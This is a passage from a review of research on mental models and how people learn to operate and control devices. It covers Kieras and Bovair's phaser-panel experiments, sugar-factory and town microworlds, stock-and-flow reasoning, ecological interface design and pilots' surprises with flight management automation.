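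The boundaries between "mental model" and related terms are also unclear. Li, Kim and Lou (2026), in *Into the black box*, used focus groups to study how lay people think AI chatbots work, and called the results folk theories. Cena and Grasso (2025), in *Exploring users' mental models of conversational agents*, used the term "mental models" in their review of research on chatbots and voice assistants. Many researchers use the terms interchangeably, although one could reserve "folk theory" for explanations that people share and "sensemaking" for the process of working out what is going on.

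A more serious complaint is that analysts can use a mental model to explain any error after the fact. When an operator presses the wrong button, an analyst can propose a false belief that would make it the right one. Some such belief always exists, so this kind of explanation can't fail. Rouse and Morris describe a mathematical version of this problem. Engineers assume that an operator has a certain model of the system, calculate how well such an operator would perform, and adjust the model until the calculation matches the data. But there are infinitely many imperfect models, so a good match does not show that the operator has the one the engineers chose.

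Researchers can explain much routine behaviour without a mental model. The National Research Council report describes methods that predict how long a practised user will take to carry out a computer command by adding up times for keystrokes, hand movements and mental preparation. These predictions are reasonably accurate and require no assumptions about how the user thinks the software works.

The case for mental models depends on how people act in new situations, where they have no practised sequence to repeat. On this view, a key feature of a mental model is that a person can "run" it, trying out an action mentally before choosing it. Kieras and Bovair, in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, found that a model helped people when it let them infer the operating steps directly. Rouse and Morris argue that researchers should stop looking for the one true model in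 someone's head and instead ask whether the concept helps with design and training.

A mental model is justified as an explanation if it predicts behaviour that the researcher has not yet seen. The woman at the automatic door, for example, might need it to stay open while she fetches something from her car. If she believes that the plate controls the door, she should put a heavy suitcase on the floor just outside the doorway and expect the door to stay open. Someone who had only learned to walk up and wait would have no reason to do that. A researcher who wrote down this prediction beforehand and then saw her do it would have good evidence for the plate theory. If she stood there waving her arms instead, the researcher would have to give the theory up.

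## An invented control panel: teaching how a device works or how to operate it

Kieras and Bovair hypothesized that explaining a device's mechanism helps learners only if they can use the explanation to infer what to do. They mention two examples as reasons to doubt that operators need a structural model. Most people can dial an overseas call without knowing how the telephone network works. And in the early 1980s, some large makers of word processors had apparently decided that their manuals should explain only how to get jobs done, and many people learned the machines well enough. In experiments published in 1984, Kieras and Bovair tested their hypothesis with a control panel they had invented, so that nobody could have used it before.

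### The panel and the story

The panel had a power switch, a selector with three positions (MA, N and SA), two push buttons (FM and FS) and four lights. The goal was to make one of the lights flash. Normally, the learner turned on the power, set the selector to MA and pressed FM (or set it to SA and pressed FS), then returned the selector to N and turned the power off. Sometimes the computer behind the panel simulated a fault. The learner could work around some faults by using the other setting and button. For the rest, the learner was supposed to report an error and shut the panel down.

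One group first read an explanation based on the television series *Star Trek*, in which the panel fired the phasers, the starship Enterprise's energy weapons. Power flowed from the ship to a booster, and then to a main and a secondary accumulator, which stored it. The selector determined which accumulator could supply the phasers, and each accumulator had its own firing button. A light came on only if its part was working and receiving energy, and the secondary accumulator had no light.

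The explanation did not cover how a booster or an accumulator works inside. Learners had to answer every quiz question correctly before continuing, and a diagram of the system stayed on the wall during training. The rote group received none of this and learned the same procedures as sequences of settings and button presses.

### Learning time, memory and shortcuts

In the first experiment, two groups of 20 people learned ten procedures, two normal ones and eight for faults. They practised each until they got it right three times in a row. The explanation group needed an average of 194 seconds per procedure and the rote group 270, so the explanation saved about 760 seconds over the ten. But learning the explanation had taken an average of 1,141 seconds, so the explanation group spent about six minutes more in total.

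At an average of 76 seconds saved per procedure, the explanation would have saved as much time as it took after about 15 procedures. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because about four-fifths of the saving came from only three of the ten procedures. One was the first procedure learned. The other two introduced a failed accumulator, and the rote group took 390 and 380 seconds to learn them, compared with 183 and 137 for the explanation group. Someone who knows there are two accumulators will readily think of trying the second when the first fails. The groups did not differ reliably on the other seven procedures, so the explanation might have saved little time on further procedures of a familiar kind.

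The experimenters then took the diagram down and tested everyone three times, twice that day and once about a week later. The explanation group carried out a correct procedure in 80% of trials overall and the rote group in 67%. After a week the gap was smaller, 78% to 71%. The explanation group was also faster, typically by about 20%.

Kieras and Bovair deliberately put unnecessary steps into four of the procedures. For example, if the booster's light stays off when the power comes on, neither accumulator can receive energy, so the operator can report the fault without first setting the selector and pressing a button. A week after training, the explanation group took 48% of the available shortcuts, while the rote group took 16%.

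In one fault, the main accumulator's light is on but the phasers do not fire. The phasers must be broken, and the secondary accumulator cannot help because it feeds the same phasers. In the final test, only two of the 18 people in the explanation group and four of the 19 in the rote group handled this fault correctly. Most people in both groups tried the secondary accumulator anyway. They seem to have merged the fault procedures into a habit of always trying both accumulators. The explanation group knew enough to see that this was pointless, but most of them did not use that knowledge.

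The explanation group also gave up without pressing a firing button more often than the rote group did. This accounted for 28% of their errors, against 5% of the rote group's. Kieras and Bovair took the different pattern of errors as evidence that the story had not simply made people try harder. The difference also means that a structural model can do some harm, perhaps because people who can reason about a device sometimes reach a wrong conclusion and do not check it.

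### Working out the procedures

In the second experiment, ten people had to work out the procedures themselves while thinking aloud. The five who knew the story took an average of 7.4 actions to fire the phasers, and the minimum for the setting they chose was seven. Four of them used exactly seven. The fifth tried to fire before turning on the power, to see whether the accumulators still held a charge, which was a sensible test because accumulators store energy.

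Four of the five people without the story began with the other setting. It needed only five actions, but they took an average of 26, mostly working from left to right or trying every combination. On their first fault, the group without the story tried an average of 46.6 actions, compared with 9.8 for the group with it. By the last round of trials, the group without the story had learned equally efficient procedures through trial and error, and both groups needed between eight and nine actions per fault.

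People who weren't given the story also found the panel harder to understand. One said, "It seems totally random", and others suspected the experimenters of changing the rules. Some thought that every second trial would fail. They were wrong about the panel, but the mistake was understandable because working and faulty trials did alternate in the first round.

### Which part of the explanation helped

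The story might have helped because it was fun, because it gave the device a purpose, or because it showed how the parts were connected. *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model* (Kieras, 1984) reports a third experiment that separated these possibilities. Thirty people had to work out what to do in ten situations. One group read the *Star Trek* story with the connections and controls. A second group read the same account of the connections with the fantasy removed and the phasers renamed a "pulser". A third group read an imaginary physics of phasers, including dilithium crystals and "energon rings", that left out the controls. The fourth group read no explanation.

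| Average number of actions tried | Without the fantasy | With the fantasy |
|---|---|---|
| Without the connections | 24.3 | 17.7 |
| With the connections | 6.3 | 6.3 |

Knowing the connections made a large difference. The fantasy made no statistically reliable difference, although the groups without the connections had only five people each, so a modest effect could easily have gone undetected. The fantasy added nothing for people who knew the connections.

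The useful part of the explanation fits into three lines:

- ship's power → power switch → booster → both accumulators
- main accumulator → selector at MA and button FM → phasers
- secondary accumulator → selector at SA and button FS → phasers

A learner can work out the procedure by tracing the energy back from the phasers. The main accumulator feeds the phasers when the selector is at MA and someone presses FM, so the plan includes both actions. The booster feeds the accumulator, and the ship feeds the booster when the power switch is on, so the plan also includes turning on the switch. The search can stop there because the ship is a source of energy. Ordinary experience with equipment suggests turning on the power first, then setting the selector, then pressing the button.

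The same lines help with faults. Suppose the booster's light comes on but the main accumulator's does not. Energy is leaving the booster but the main accumulator is not storing it, so the learner can go straight to SA and FS. If the phasers still do not fire, either the secondary accumulator or the phasers have failed. The secondary accumulator has no light, so the learner cannot tell which. But there is no other route to try, so the learner can report the error.

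Kieras turned this reasoning into a computer program with 59 if-then rules, most of which would work for any device in which energy either flows along a path or does not. To simulate a different device, he needed to change only the list of connections. The program predicted where people would pause longer between actions because they had more to infer, and the recorded times supported the predictions. This partly answers the complaint that a mental model can explain anything after the fact, since the rules are explicit and the predictions could have failed. But the test was not wholly independent, because Kieras had also built into the program some habits he had seen in his participants, such as turning on the power without working out why.

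### Calculators and circuits

Frank Halasz and Thomas Moran's calculator experiment (1983) shows more directly where an explanation stops helping. According to *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, they taught some students step-by-step sequences for standard calculations, and gave others instructions that included an account of the calculator's internal registers and stack. The two groups did equally well on standard problems, but those who had learned the account did better on novel ones. (The same review says that Kieras and Bovair found no benefit from explanation, which contradicts their own report.)

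A Hewlett-Packard calculator that Smith and Collins (1983) describe in *Applied Cognitive Science* shows why this might happen. It keeps numbers in a stack of four registers, one above another. To add 2 and 6, a person presses 2, ENTER, 6 and plus. Memorising that sequence is enough for any simple sum, but a person may also need to work out (2 + 6) × (3 + 4) without having been taught a sequence for it. Someone who knows about the stack can infer that the 8 from the first sum will move up the stack and stay there while they add 3 and 4, and that the multiplication key will then multiply 8 by 7. Someone who knows only the sequence for sums might write the 8 on paper and type it in again.

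Explanation can also help with a routine task if people are doing it for the first time. Smith and Collins report an experiment in which people assembled a simple circuit with a battery, a switch and a bulb. Some received only the steps, while others also read about the circuit's structure or how electricity would flow through it. Both kinds of explanation helped people read the steps faster, carry them out more accurately, remember them, and find the fault in a defective version.

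The best explanation depends on the problem. Dedre and Donald Gentner taught some people that electric current is like water in pipes and others that it is like a crowd moving through corridors, with resistors as gates. The people taught the crowd analogy answered questions about resistors in parallel more accurately, since it is easy to see that two gates let more people through than one. The two groups did equally well on other kinds of circuit.

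### When how-it-works teaching pays

According to Kieras and Bovair, explaining how a device works is worthwhile when operators have to infer a procedure and need to know the mechanism to do so. This happens when the device is new to them, they want it to do something unusual, a part has failed, or they have forgotten the steps after a long break. People using an ordinary telephone don't need the explanation, because there are few procedures and the task suggests most of the steps. Experts may rarely need it either, if they have already learned procedures for a wide range of faults.

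The explanation can be shallow, as the phaser story was, but it has to connect the mechanism to the operator's goals and controls, and it must stay true when something breaks. Johan de Kleer and John Seely Brown, whose work Smith and Collins summarise, argued that a description of a part should not assume that the whole system is working. Under this rule, "The accumulator fires the phasers" should become "The accumulator passes on energy if it is receiving energy and is intact", which a learner can use to work out what a broken accumulator would do.

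### Pilots and failed sensors

People can receive a suitable explanation and still fail to use it, as most of the explanation group did with the broken phasers. *Using problem-based exploratory training to improve pilot understanding of autopilot functions* (van Leeuwen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) tested whether practice at finding faults helps. The participants were 45 Dutch general aviation pilots qualified to fly on instruments but not to fly any aircraft type that needs its own licence. All had the same short lesson on how the autopilot worked, then trained for two hours in a moving simulator of a light twin-engined aircraft.

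An autopilot has a "what feeds what" structure much like the panel's. Sensors feed the autopilot's modes, and the modes drive motors that move the control surfaces. If the tube that measures airspeed is blocked, the mode that climbs at a chosen airspeed becomes unreliable, but the mode that climbs at a chosen vertical speed still works. If the motor that moves the elevator fails, the autopilot cannot control the climb, but its display can still show the pilot how to fly the climb by hand.

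The pilots practised five such failures, each twice. Before the first attempt, instructors told the 15 pilots in the control group what would fail and how to respond. Another 15 had to find the fault by themselves. The last 15 also had to find it, but received two hints, such as being asked whether they could tell which heading they were flying. Everyone learned the solution before the second attempt.

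All 45 pilots then flew six test scenarios, four with new failures and two with failures they had practised. After each one they said what they thought had gone wrong. The pilots who had explored with hints were right 74% of the time, those who had explored without hints 51%, and the control group 49%. Pilots did about as well on the new failures as on the practised ones.

The unguided explorers were the only group to choose the best working autopilot modes significantly faster than the control group. Both groups of explorers averaged just over two minutes, with no reliable difference between them, while the control group averaged about two and a half. These times exclude pilots who never found the best modes. The unguided explorers could evidently choose a suitable mode quickly without being better than the control group at saying what had failed, so speed is a poor measure of what they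 understood.

A written test after training would not have shown the benefit of the hints. The median score was 7 out of 10 for the guided explorers and the control group, and 6 for the unguided explorers, with no significant difference between groups. However, the guided explorers were better at applying what they knew when the aircraft was not behaving as it should.

All the groups learned the structure of the system, so the experiment compares ways of practising and does not show how much explaining the structure helped. The test took place on the same day as the training, so it is unknown whether the advantage would last until a real failure months later.

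### What explanation costs, and what a list leaves out

The most practical objection to teaching how a device works is that it takes longer, by six minutes in the first panel experiment. Learners may also misremember the explanation and do worse than if they had never heard it, and an accurate explanation of a very complex system may be too long to be worth learning. Van Leeuwen and colleagues add that training can demand too much working memory if learners must discover everything unaided. In their experiment, though, the guided and unguided explorers reported similar mental effort, so the hints probably did not help by reducing overload.

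Defenders of explanation reply that procedures fail in situations nobody listed, but the phaser panel is a poor example of this because its designers could list every situation. Four hidden parts can fail, which gives 16 combinations of working and broken parts, or 32 situations across the two firing commands. Many of these look the same from the outside and call for the same steps, and the ten procedures cover them all. If learners only ever had to follow those procedures, and someone had already removed the wasted steps, the rote group's training would have been enough.

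But the ten procedures don't cover faults in the panel itself, such as the broken wires, faulty buttons and dead lights that participants in the second experiment suggested. If the main accumulator's bulb were dead, a rote learner would follow the procedure for a failed accumulator. Someone who knew the connections could try FM anyway, see the phasers fire, and conclude that only the bulb had failed.

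An aircraft has far more parts than the invented control panel, and its designers cannot write a procedure for every combination of failures. But reasoning from how the aircraft works takes time, and a crew may have only seconds. This is a good argument for procedures in common, urgent emergencies, where engineers can work out the response beforehand and pilots can practise it. Van Leeuwen and colleagues accept that checklists are extremely useful in such cases, and recommend exploration only after pilots have learned the basics by instruction.

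## Simulated factories and towns: controlling a system one cannot explain

Unlike Kieras and Bovair's phaser panel, which changed only when somebody touched it, a factory or a town keeps changing while the person in charge is thinking, and what it does next depends partly on what it did before. To study how people cope with such systems, psychologists use microworlds, which are simplified computer simulations that participants try to control. Researchers know the simulation's exact rules, so they can check participants' beliefs against them.

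Suppose the mayor of a simulated town raises taxes. Revenue rises that year, so the policy seems to work. Over the next few years, some of the richer families move away, a side effect the mayor wasn't watching for, and revenue falls. Because of the delay, the mayor doesn't connect the fall with the tax rise and raises taxes again. This is feedback, in which the results of an action influence later ones, and here it makes the problem worse. Intuition works best when an effect follows its cause quickly and always in the same way.

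### The sugar factory

A microworld can be hard to understand even if it has only one rule. Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, asked people to control simple simulated systems and then answer written questions about them. One was a sugar factory. In each round the participant chose how many workers to employ, saw how much sugar the factory made, and chose again. Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, give the rule:

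output = 2 × workforce − previous output + a random term

Here the workforce is measured in hundreds of workers and the output in thousands of tons. Both run from 1 to 12, and the program sets any result outside that range to the nearest limit. The random term is zero in a third of the rounds and otherwise moves the output up or down by 1,000 tons. The participant knows none of this and is trying to make 9,000 tons.

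The table follows three managers who all start from an output of 6,000 tons, and it leaves out the random term. The third manager finds the halfway point between the present output and the target in thousands of tons, rounds it up, and hires that many hundred workers. When output is 6,000 tons and the target is 9,000, the halfway point is 7.5, so this manager hires 800 workers.

| Round | Always hires 900 | Hires 1,100 if output is low, 700 if it is high | Hires halfway to the target |
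|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,000 | 12,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 6,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 12,000 | 12,000 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 6,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |

Holding the workforce steady makes the output swing. If the workforce is *W* and the last output was *W* + *d*, the next output is 2*W* − (*W* + *d*), or *W* − *d*. An output 3,000 tons too high is therefore followed by one 3,000 tons too low, and the swing does not shrink by itself. If the output were exactly 9,000 tons, it would stay there until the random term pushed it to, say, 10,000. It would then alternate between 8,000 and 10,000 until another random change widened or narrowed the swing.

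The second manager does what most people would call common sense and gets the worst results. A manager who has just made 12,000 tons and wants 9,000 should hire 1,000 or 1,100 workers, more than the 900 needed to keep output steady at 9,000. The third manager's outputs all count as successes because the experimenters accepted anything from 8,000 to 10,000 tons.

### Better control without better answers

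Practice made Berry and Broadbent's participants significantly better at controlling the systems but no better at answering questions about them. Verbal instruction did the reverse. A typical question gave a workforce of 600, an output of 6,000 tons and a new workforce of 900, and asked for the next output. (It is 12,000.)

Participants who were better at controlling the system tended to be worse at answering questions about it. Buchner and colleagues report that nine of the ten correlations in the original study were negative, with an average of −0.31, though only one was statistically significant by itself. Broadbent and his colleagues came to think that people have two ways of learning. One is selective, takes effort and produces knowledge that people can report. In the other, people passively absorb which events go together and can use that knowledge without being able to put it into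 words.

If this is right, it is hard to find out what operators believe by asking them. But people can control the factory without having learned its rule. In *The role of implicit memory in controlling a dynamic system*, Dienes and Fahey (1998) describe their 1995 experiment, which indicated that people learn something like a look-up table of responses that worked in particular situations. One entry might be that 800 workers worked well at 6,000 tons. A person with enough of these entries can run the factory, but the entries do not include what would happen with 900 workers at 6,000 tons.

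In the later experiment, people did better in situations they had met before, whether or not they could recognise them. So some of the knowledge may be unconscious, as Broadbent thought, but it consists of remembered cases rather than an understanding of the equation.

### Whether the questions tested the right knowledge

Buchner and colleagues, who included Berry, offered a simpler explanation for the negative correlations. People who controlled the factory well kept returning to the target, so they saw the same few changes of output repeatedly, while people who controlled it badly saw many more. The questions were drawn from the whole range of changes, so the poor controllers had already seen more of the answers.

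Buchner and colleagues tested this on 38 students in Bonn, who each played two blocks of 30 rounds. In the second block, students who saw a greater variety of changes spent fewer rounds on target (a correlation of −0.40) and answered more questions correctly (0.37). Students were right on 56% of the questions about changes they had seen and 39% of the others. However, the direct correlation between control and correct answers was only −0.10 and not significant. It was −0.73 among the 28 students who were neither very good nor very bad at both, but the researchers had selected that group using the same two scores, so the correlation is weaker evidence than its size suggests.

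Variety doesn't always help, either. In a second experiment, one group had a new target in each block and so saw more kinds of change than a group whose target stayed the same. The group with new targets answered fewer questions correctly, 8.2 out of 24 compared with 9.7. Buchner and colleagues had predicted the opposite, and they suggest that this group saw too many different changes to remember any of them well.

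Some of the knowledge that helps with control may also be too crude to help with the questions. Five of the 38 students said it was important to keep the workforce at about 900. Buchner and colleagues simulated 5,000 managers who always hired exactly 900, and they hit the target in an average of 10.3 rounds out of 30. The real students managed 7.6 in their first block and about 9 in their second. (Berry and Broadbent's participants did somewhat better.) So a student could get a respectable score without responding to the factory's behaviour or learning anything the questions asked about.

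The simulated managers all acted identically, but their scores ranged from 0 to 29. The original experiment gave each participant a different random sequence, so some of its "good controllers" were probably just lucky.

The finding that practice improves control without improving answers to questions about the system still holds. The replies explain it without assuming an unconscious model of the factory, because the two tests draw on different knowledge. They also suggest that operators who keep a system on target have the fewest chances to learn how it behaves off target.

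### Running a town

The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner wanted problems closer to those that politicians face. He observed that most people who wrote to newspapers about political problems thought they could do much better if given the chance, so he had participants run simulated industrial firms, a developing country, and a small central European town called Lohhausen. Lohhausen had more than 2,000 variables, and its mayors did rather badly on average. Their intelligence test scores had little to do with how well they governed.

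Participants running the simulated town of Lohhausen could not have memorized the right response to each situation, because the same situation hardly ever came up twice. Dörner was therefore more interested in how people approached the task than in whether they could state the system's rules. Some never turned a vague goal, such as the welfare of the citizens, into anything they could check. Some dealt with whatever complaint was loudest. Others moved from one subject to the next as each became difficult, or concentrated on a small problem they could handle. Many gave orders and never checked their effects.

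Dörner and Güss (2022), in *Human error in complex problem solving and dynamic decision making*, expanded the catalogue to 24 errors and tied them to the steps of solving a problem, from setting goals onwards. They drew on simulations in which people ran a chocolate company, fought wildfires, or helped a semi-nomadic people in the Sahel. In the Sahel simulation, drilling wells is an obvious way to help, but the herds then grow until there are too many cattle for the pasture and groundwater.

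Like a mental model, a catalogue of errors can explain any failure after the fact, and successful participants may have made the same errors. Training is a better test because people who learn to avoid the errors should do better if the errors cause the failures. In *Some Evidence for the Effectiveness of a Brief Error Management Training*, Hermida and Güss taught half of their participants about 16 common errors and found some evidence that the training helped. Seventy-six people ran the chocolate company and 99 fought the wildfires.

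### Counting shoppers

People might fail at running Lohhausen simply because it is so large. But Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008), in *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, removed nearly everything that makes a dynamic system complicated, including delays and feedback, and people still made mistakes. Participants saw how many people entered and left a department store each minute. The number of people in the store is a stock, a quantity that builds up or runs down, and the numbers entering and leaving each minute are its flows.

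The first two rows below are from one version of the problem. The last row, which participants did not see, keeps a running total.

| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering | 9 | 10 | 9 | 14 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 8 |
| Leaving | 8 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 13 | 11 | 15 | 12 |
| Change since the start | +1 | +6 | +7 | +9 | +10 | +12 | +12 | +10 | +1 | −3 | −8 | −12 |

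Finding when the store is fullest doesn't require a running total. The number of people inside rises until minute 7, because more people enter than leave. After that it only falls, and by more than it rose, so the store is emptiest at the end.

Cronin and colleagues first gave a version covering 30 minutes, drawn as a line graph, to 173 graduate students at MIT who had all studied calculus. About 95% could say when the most people entered and when the most people left, so they could read the graph. But only 44% could say when the store was fullest, and 31% when it was emptiest. The most common wrong answers were the minutes when the store was filling fastest and emptying fastest, which would be minutes 2 and 9 in the table above. Cronin and colleagues call this the correlation heuristic, an assumption that a stock should follow the same pattern as its flows.

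They then gave the 12-minute version to another 271 students as a line graph, a bar graph, a table or plain text. Students did best with the bar graph. On the two questions about the stock, 69% and 55% of them answered correctly, compared with 52% and 41% of those given the line graph, but the differences were not statistically significant. The table and the text were no better than the graphs.

The displays did affect which mistakes people made. Among those who were wrong about when the store was fullest, 44% of the line-graph group picked the minute when it was filling fastest, compared with 16% for the bar graph and 3% for the table. On a line graph, that minute stands out as the widest gap between the lines. People using the table had to work it out, and more of them said the answer couldn't be determined. A clearer display of the flows doesn't help much if people can already read the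 flows but have trouble with how they add up.

Replacing the shoppers with water in a bathtub did not help either, although the groups in that comparison were small. In another experiment, students could leave early once all their answers were right, and the only feedback they got was which answers were wrong. Only 16% answered the question about the fullest minute correctly on the first try, and 81% had done so after six tries. The rest were still wrong when the hour ran out.

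In the most basic test, a store started empty, and every minute ten people entered and five left. Of 37 undergraduates, 18 failed to write down the correct number of people inside each minute. Most of those 18 wrote 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 instead of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25. Unlike the sugar factory's managers, they had all the information they needed and no hidden rule to discover.

### A display that shows the constraints

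A water tank in a process plant poses the same problem as the store. An operator who confuses the water level with the inflow could let the tank run dry while the inflow is rising. Engineers cannot easily correct this confusion, but they can design a display that shows how the flows and the level are related.

Vicente (1991), in *Supporting knowledge-based behavior through ecological interface design*, tested this approach on DURESS, short for Dual Reservoir System Simulation. DURESS simulates a feedwater system in which pumps and valves supply two heated reservoirs. The operator has to deliver water from each at the required rate and temperature. Two physical laws limit what can happen in each reservoir:

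- change in volume = water in − water out
- change in stored heat = heat in with the water + heat from the heater − heat out with the water

A conventional display shows the pumps, valves and heaters and their settings, and the operator has to work out the rest. Vicente's alternative adds the balances of water and heat. It draws a reservoir's inflow above its outflow and joins them with a line, so a slanting line means the volume is changing. If the line shows more water entering than leaving but the level is dropping, the reservoir may have a leak. Designers call this approach ecological interface design, and *What does an ecological interface look like* (2018) explains that what these displays share is an analysis of the constraints on the work, so they can look very different from each other.

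Klaus Christoffersen, Christopher Hunter and Vicente compared the two kinds of display over six months, much longer than most microworld experiments. Participants started up the system, tuned it, shut it down and dealt with routine and non-routine faults. *Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance* reports that people with the ecological display detected faults faster, diagnosed them more accurately and compensated for them sooner, although individuals differed widely. At the end, the two groups swapped displays.

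The better diagnoses show that people could understand the plant while looking at the display, but not that they retained this understanding without it. The students in the long-run studies also wrote "control recipes", instructions for running the system, which gave the researchers some evidence of what they knew. According to Borst, Visser and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Short-Term Training Effects of Ecological Interfaces*, some students acquired skill and knowledge, but others, who had not actively thought about what the display showed, learned only shallowly and came to depend on it. So the display improved control of faults in general, but improved lasting understanding for only some users.

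Someone could use such a display without understanding it. Borst and colleagues studied one for air traffic control that uses triangles to mark the speeds and headings that would bring an aircraft too close to another. A novice can resolve the conflict just by steering the aircraft out of the triangle, but this may send a slow aircraft in front of a faster one, when the better practice is to put it behind.

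To make shallow learning less likely, Borst and colleagues taught the same five good practices to 16 aerospace students and let half of them train with the triangles, then took the triangles away. By the end of the two-day experiment, the groups were about equally good at detecting and resolving conflicts. But when thinking aloud, the students who had trained with the triangles reasoned more about the goals of the task, and their control reflected goals beyond avoiding conflicts. With eight students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in performance.

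Sauer, Hockey and Wastell (2000) found a similar split between understanding and control when they compared training in procedures with training in how a system works. They trained 25 people extensively on a complex control task. The type of training had little effect on how well people controlled the system, but it considerably affected their strategies and the structure of their mental models. Eight months later, 17 of them returned without having practised, and their performance did not show the general decline the researchers had expected.

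### From students to operators

Most of these results come from students, who were new to the task and faced no consequences for failing. Trained operators have procedures, alarms and colleagues, any of which might catch an error that a student working alone would miss. The simulated sugar factory is a particularly poor guide to real plants because making more sugar one day reduces output the next, which does not happen in a real factory. An engineer's knowledge of factories would not help in this simulation and might hurt performance.

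The errors with stocks and flows are more likely to carry over to operators. The MIT students were better at mathematics than most people, and experience in a field does not seem to help much. Among people with medical training, neither age nor years of medical education predicted how well they solved such problems. But these are questions on paper about an unfamiliar department store. An operator who has watched the same tank for ten years may know when it will overflow, even if the store question would puzzle them as much as anyone else.

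DURESS is closer to real work, since it was designed to resemble industrial systems and its participants had six months to learn it. But unlike real operators, they had no initial training, and Borst and colleagues think this is partly why some of them learned so little from the display. Better training might make the display more useful for learning. It might also make the display less necessary, if operators already knew how to reason about the balances of water and heat.

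Buchner and colleagues' point about good controllers applies no matter who is at the controls. An operator whose plant runs steadily for years sees even fewer kinds of change than the best managers of the sugar factory did. Simulator practice can make up for this, as long as instructors choose faults the operator has not seen.

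## Airline pilots and the flight management system

Airline pilots know far more about their machines than the students who ran simulated factories. They train on a particular aircraft, take regular tests, and use its automation on hundreds of flights a year. But most flights are uneventful, so pilots seldom see the automation do anything unfamiliar.

Much of the research concerns the flight management system, which helps pilots plan a flight and can steer the aircraft along the planned path.

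### How the system works

*Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) describes the parts of the flight management system that pilots use. The control display unit is a keyboard with a small screen, on which pilots enter the route, speeds and altitudes. It has many pages of information but shows only one at a time. The mode control panel has buttons for choosing modes and windows in which pilots dial a target speed, heading, altitude or rate of climb. The mode annunciations are short codes on the main flight display that show which modes are active and which are armed, meaning ready to take over when some condition is met.

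At the highest level of automation, pilots engage lateral navigation (LNAV) and vertical navigation (VNAV), and the computer follows the whole route they entered. This works well in cruise, when plans seldom change. Near airports, where controllers often give new instructions, pilots can use simpler modes on the panel that handle one target at a time.

The automation changes some modes without a command from the pilot. When an aircraft reaches its target altitude, for example, the automation levels it off and switches to a mode that holds the altitude. To climb again, the pilot has to engage a climb mode as well as dial in a new altitude. The automation also switches to a different climb mode to keep the speed safe if the pilot selects a rate of climb so steep that the aircraft loses too much speed. The rate of climb can then change sharply.

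### A descent that does not start

Suppose an aircraft is cruising at 35,000 feet with VNAV engaged and a descent programmed. The computer has worked out the top of descent, the point where the aircraft should start down, and the pilots expect it to do so there. The actual rule has two conditions:

- the aircraft has reached the top of descent, and
- the altitude window on the mode control panel shows a lower altitude than the present one.

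The pilots have not lowered the selected altitude from 35,000 feet, so the aircraft flies level past the top of descent and begins to slow. The longer it stays level, the further it is above its planned path and the more steeply it must descend to get back. The computer requires a lower selected altitude before it starts down as a protection, so that it cannot take the aircraft below the altitude the pilots have selected.

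Some of the pilots who told Sarter and Woods about this surprise had not realised that the altitude in the window overrides the one in the computer. The window is in plain view, but the computer's targets may be on a page that is not on the screen.

Another crew had the same surprise for a different reason. They had levelled off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000 and had not changed the cruise altitude in the computer. The aircraft flew past the top of descent and slowed from 280 knots to 190. When the pilots started the descent themselves, the computer commanded a descent of 6,000 feet per minute to regain the path, which set off an air traffic control alert and took the aircraft to its maximum speed. A pilot who knew only the rule about the window could have checked the window and found nothing wrong.

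### What pilots say surprises them

Earl Wiener's 1989 survey of Boeing 757 pilots was an early attempt to find out how common such surprises were. Among pilots with more than a year on the aircraft, about 55% agreed that the automation still surprised them, and about 20% agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. Wiener summed up the problem in three questions pilots often asked: what is it doing, why did it do that, and what will it do next?

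Sarter and Woods put the same two statements to pilots of the Boeing 737-300 at one airline. About two-thirds agreed with the first and 45% with the second. Pilots with less than 1,200 hours of experience on ordinary airline flights were more likely to agree. Only 135 of 887 pilots replied, and those with a good story may have been more willing to reply, but the stories are the most useful part of the survey. The table lists most of the categories.

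| What surprised or puzzled the pilots | Reports |
|---|---|
| The computer rejected what they typed | 54 |
| How VNAV calculates and follows its path | 38 |
| The automation changed mode without a command | 28 |
| Features they seldom used | 14 |
| Which target values were in force | 10 |
| Choosing among several ways to do a task | 10 |
| A value entered on one page did not carry over to another | 9 |
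| Approach mode would not disengage | 6 |
| What still worked after a partial failure | 3 |

When Sarter and Woods added up all the problems related to VNAV, it was the largest source of trouble. Entries were rejected because the airline's aircraft were running three slightly different versions of the software. A pilot could type an altitude restriction in a format that had worked on the last aircraft and get only the message "Invalid Entry". Pilots can also be surprised when a value does not carry over from one page to another. A pilot who enters a slower speed on the cruise page might expect it to apply to the descent too, but the descent page keeps its old speed, so the aircraft speeds up at the top of descent when the pilot expects it to slow down.

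The ratings are harder to interpret than the stories. *Rethinking Pilot Attitudes toward Automation* reports that Hutchins, Holder and Hayward repeated part of Wiener's survey ten years later with 562 pilots from a different airline and got remarkably similar patterns of answers. The researchers were suspicious of this stability. In a later project, they found that pilots who had never flown an automated aircraft expressed similar concerns to pilots who had. Perhaps both groups were repeating what pilots in general say about automation.

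The researchers used the beliefs from these interviews to predict whether survey answers to each of ten statements would cluster around one opinion or split between two, and they were right about nine. They had already seen the survey results, so this was not a strict test. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat agreement with "things still surprise me" as a count of surprises.

### Twenty pilots in a simulator

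Sarter and Woods then designed a flight that would force pilots to deal with the problems from their survey. Twenty pilots each flew for an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a training simulator. Fourteen had an average of about 1,000 hours in highly automated aircraft, and six were finishing their training on the 737-300. An instructor acted as the other pilot and as air traffic control. During quiet periods, the researchers asked the pilots what the automation would do in situations there was no time to simulate.

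Fewer than six of the pilots had trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route, but more than 14 gave wrong or incomplete answers on each of seven less common topics.

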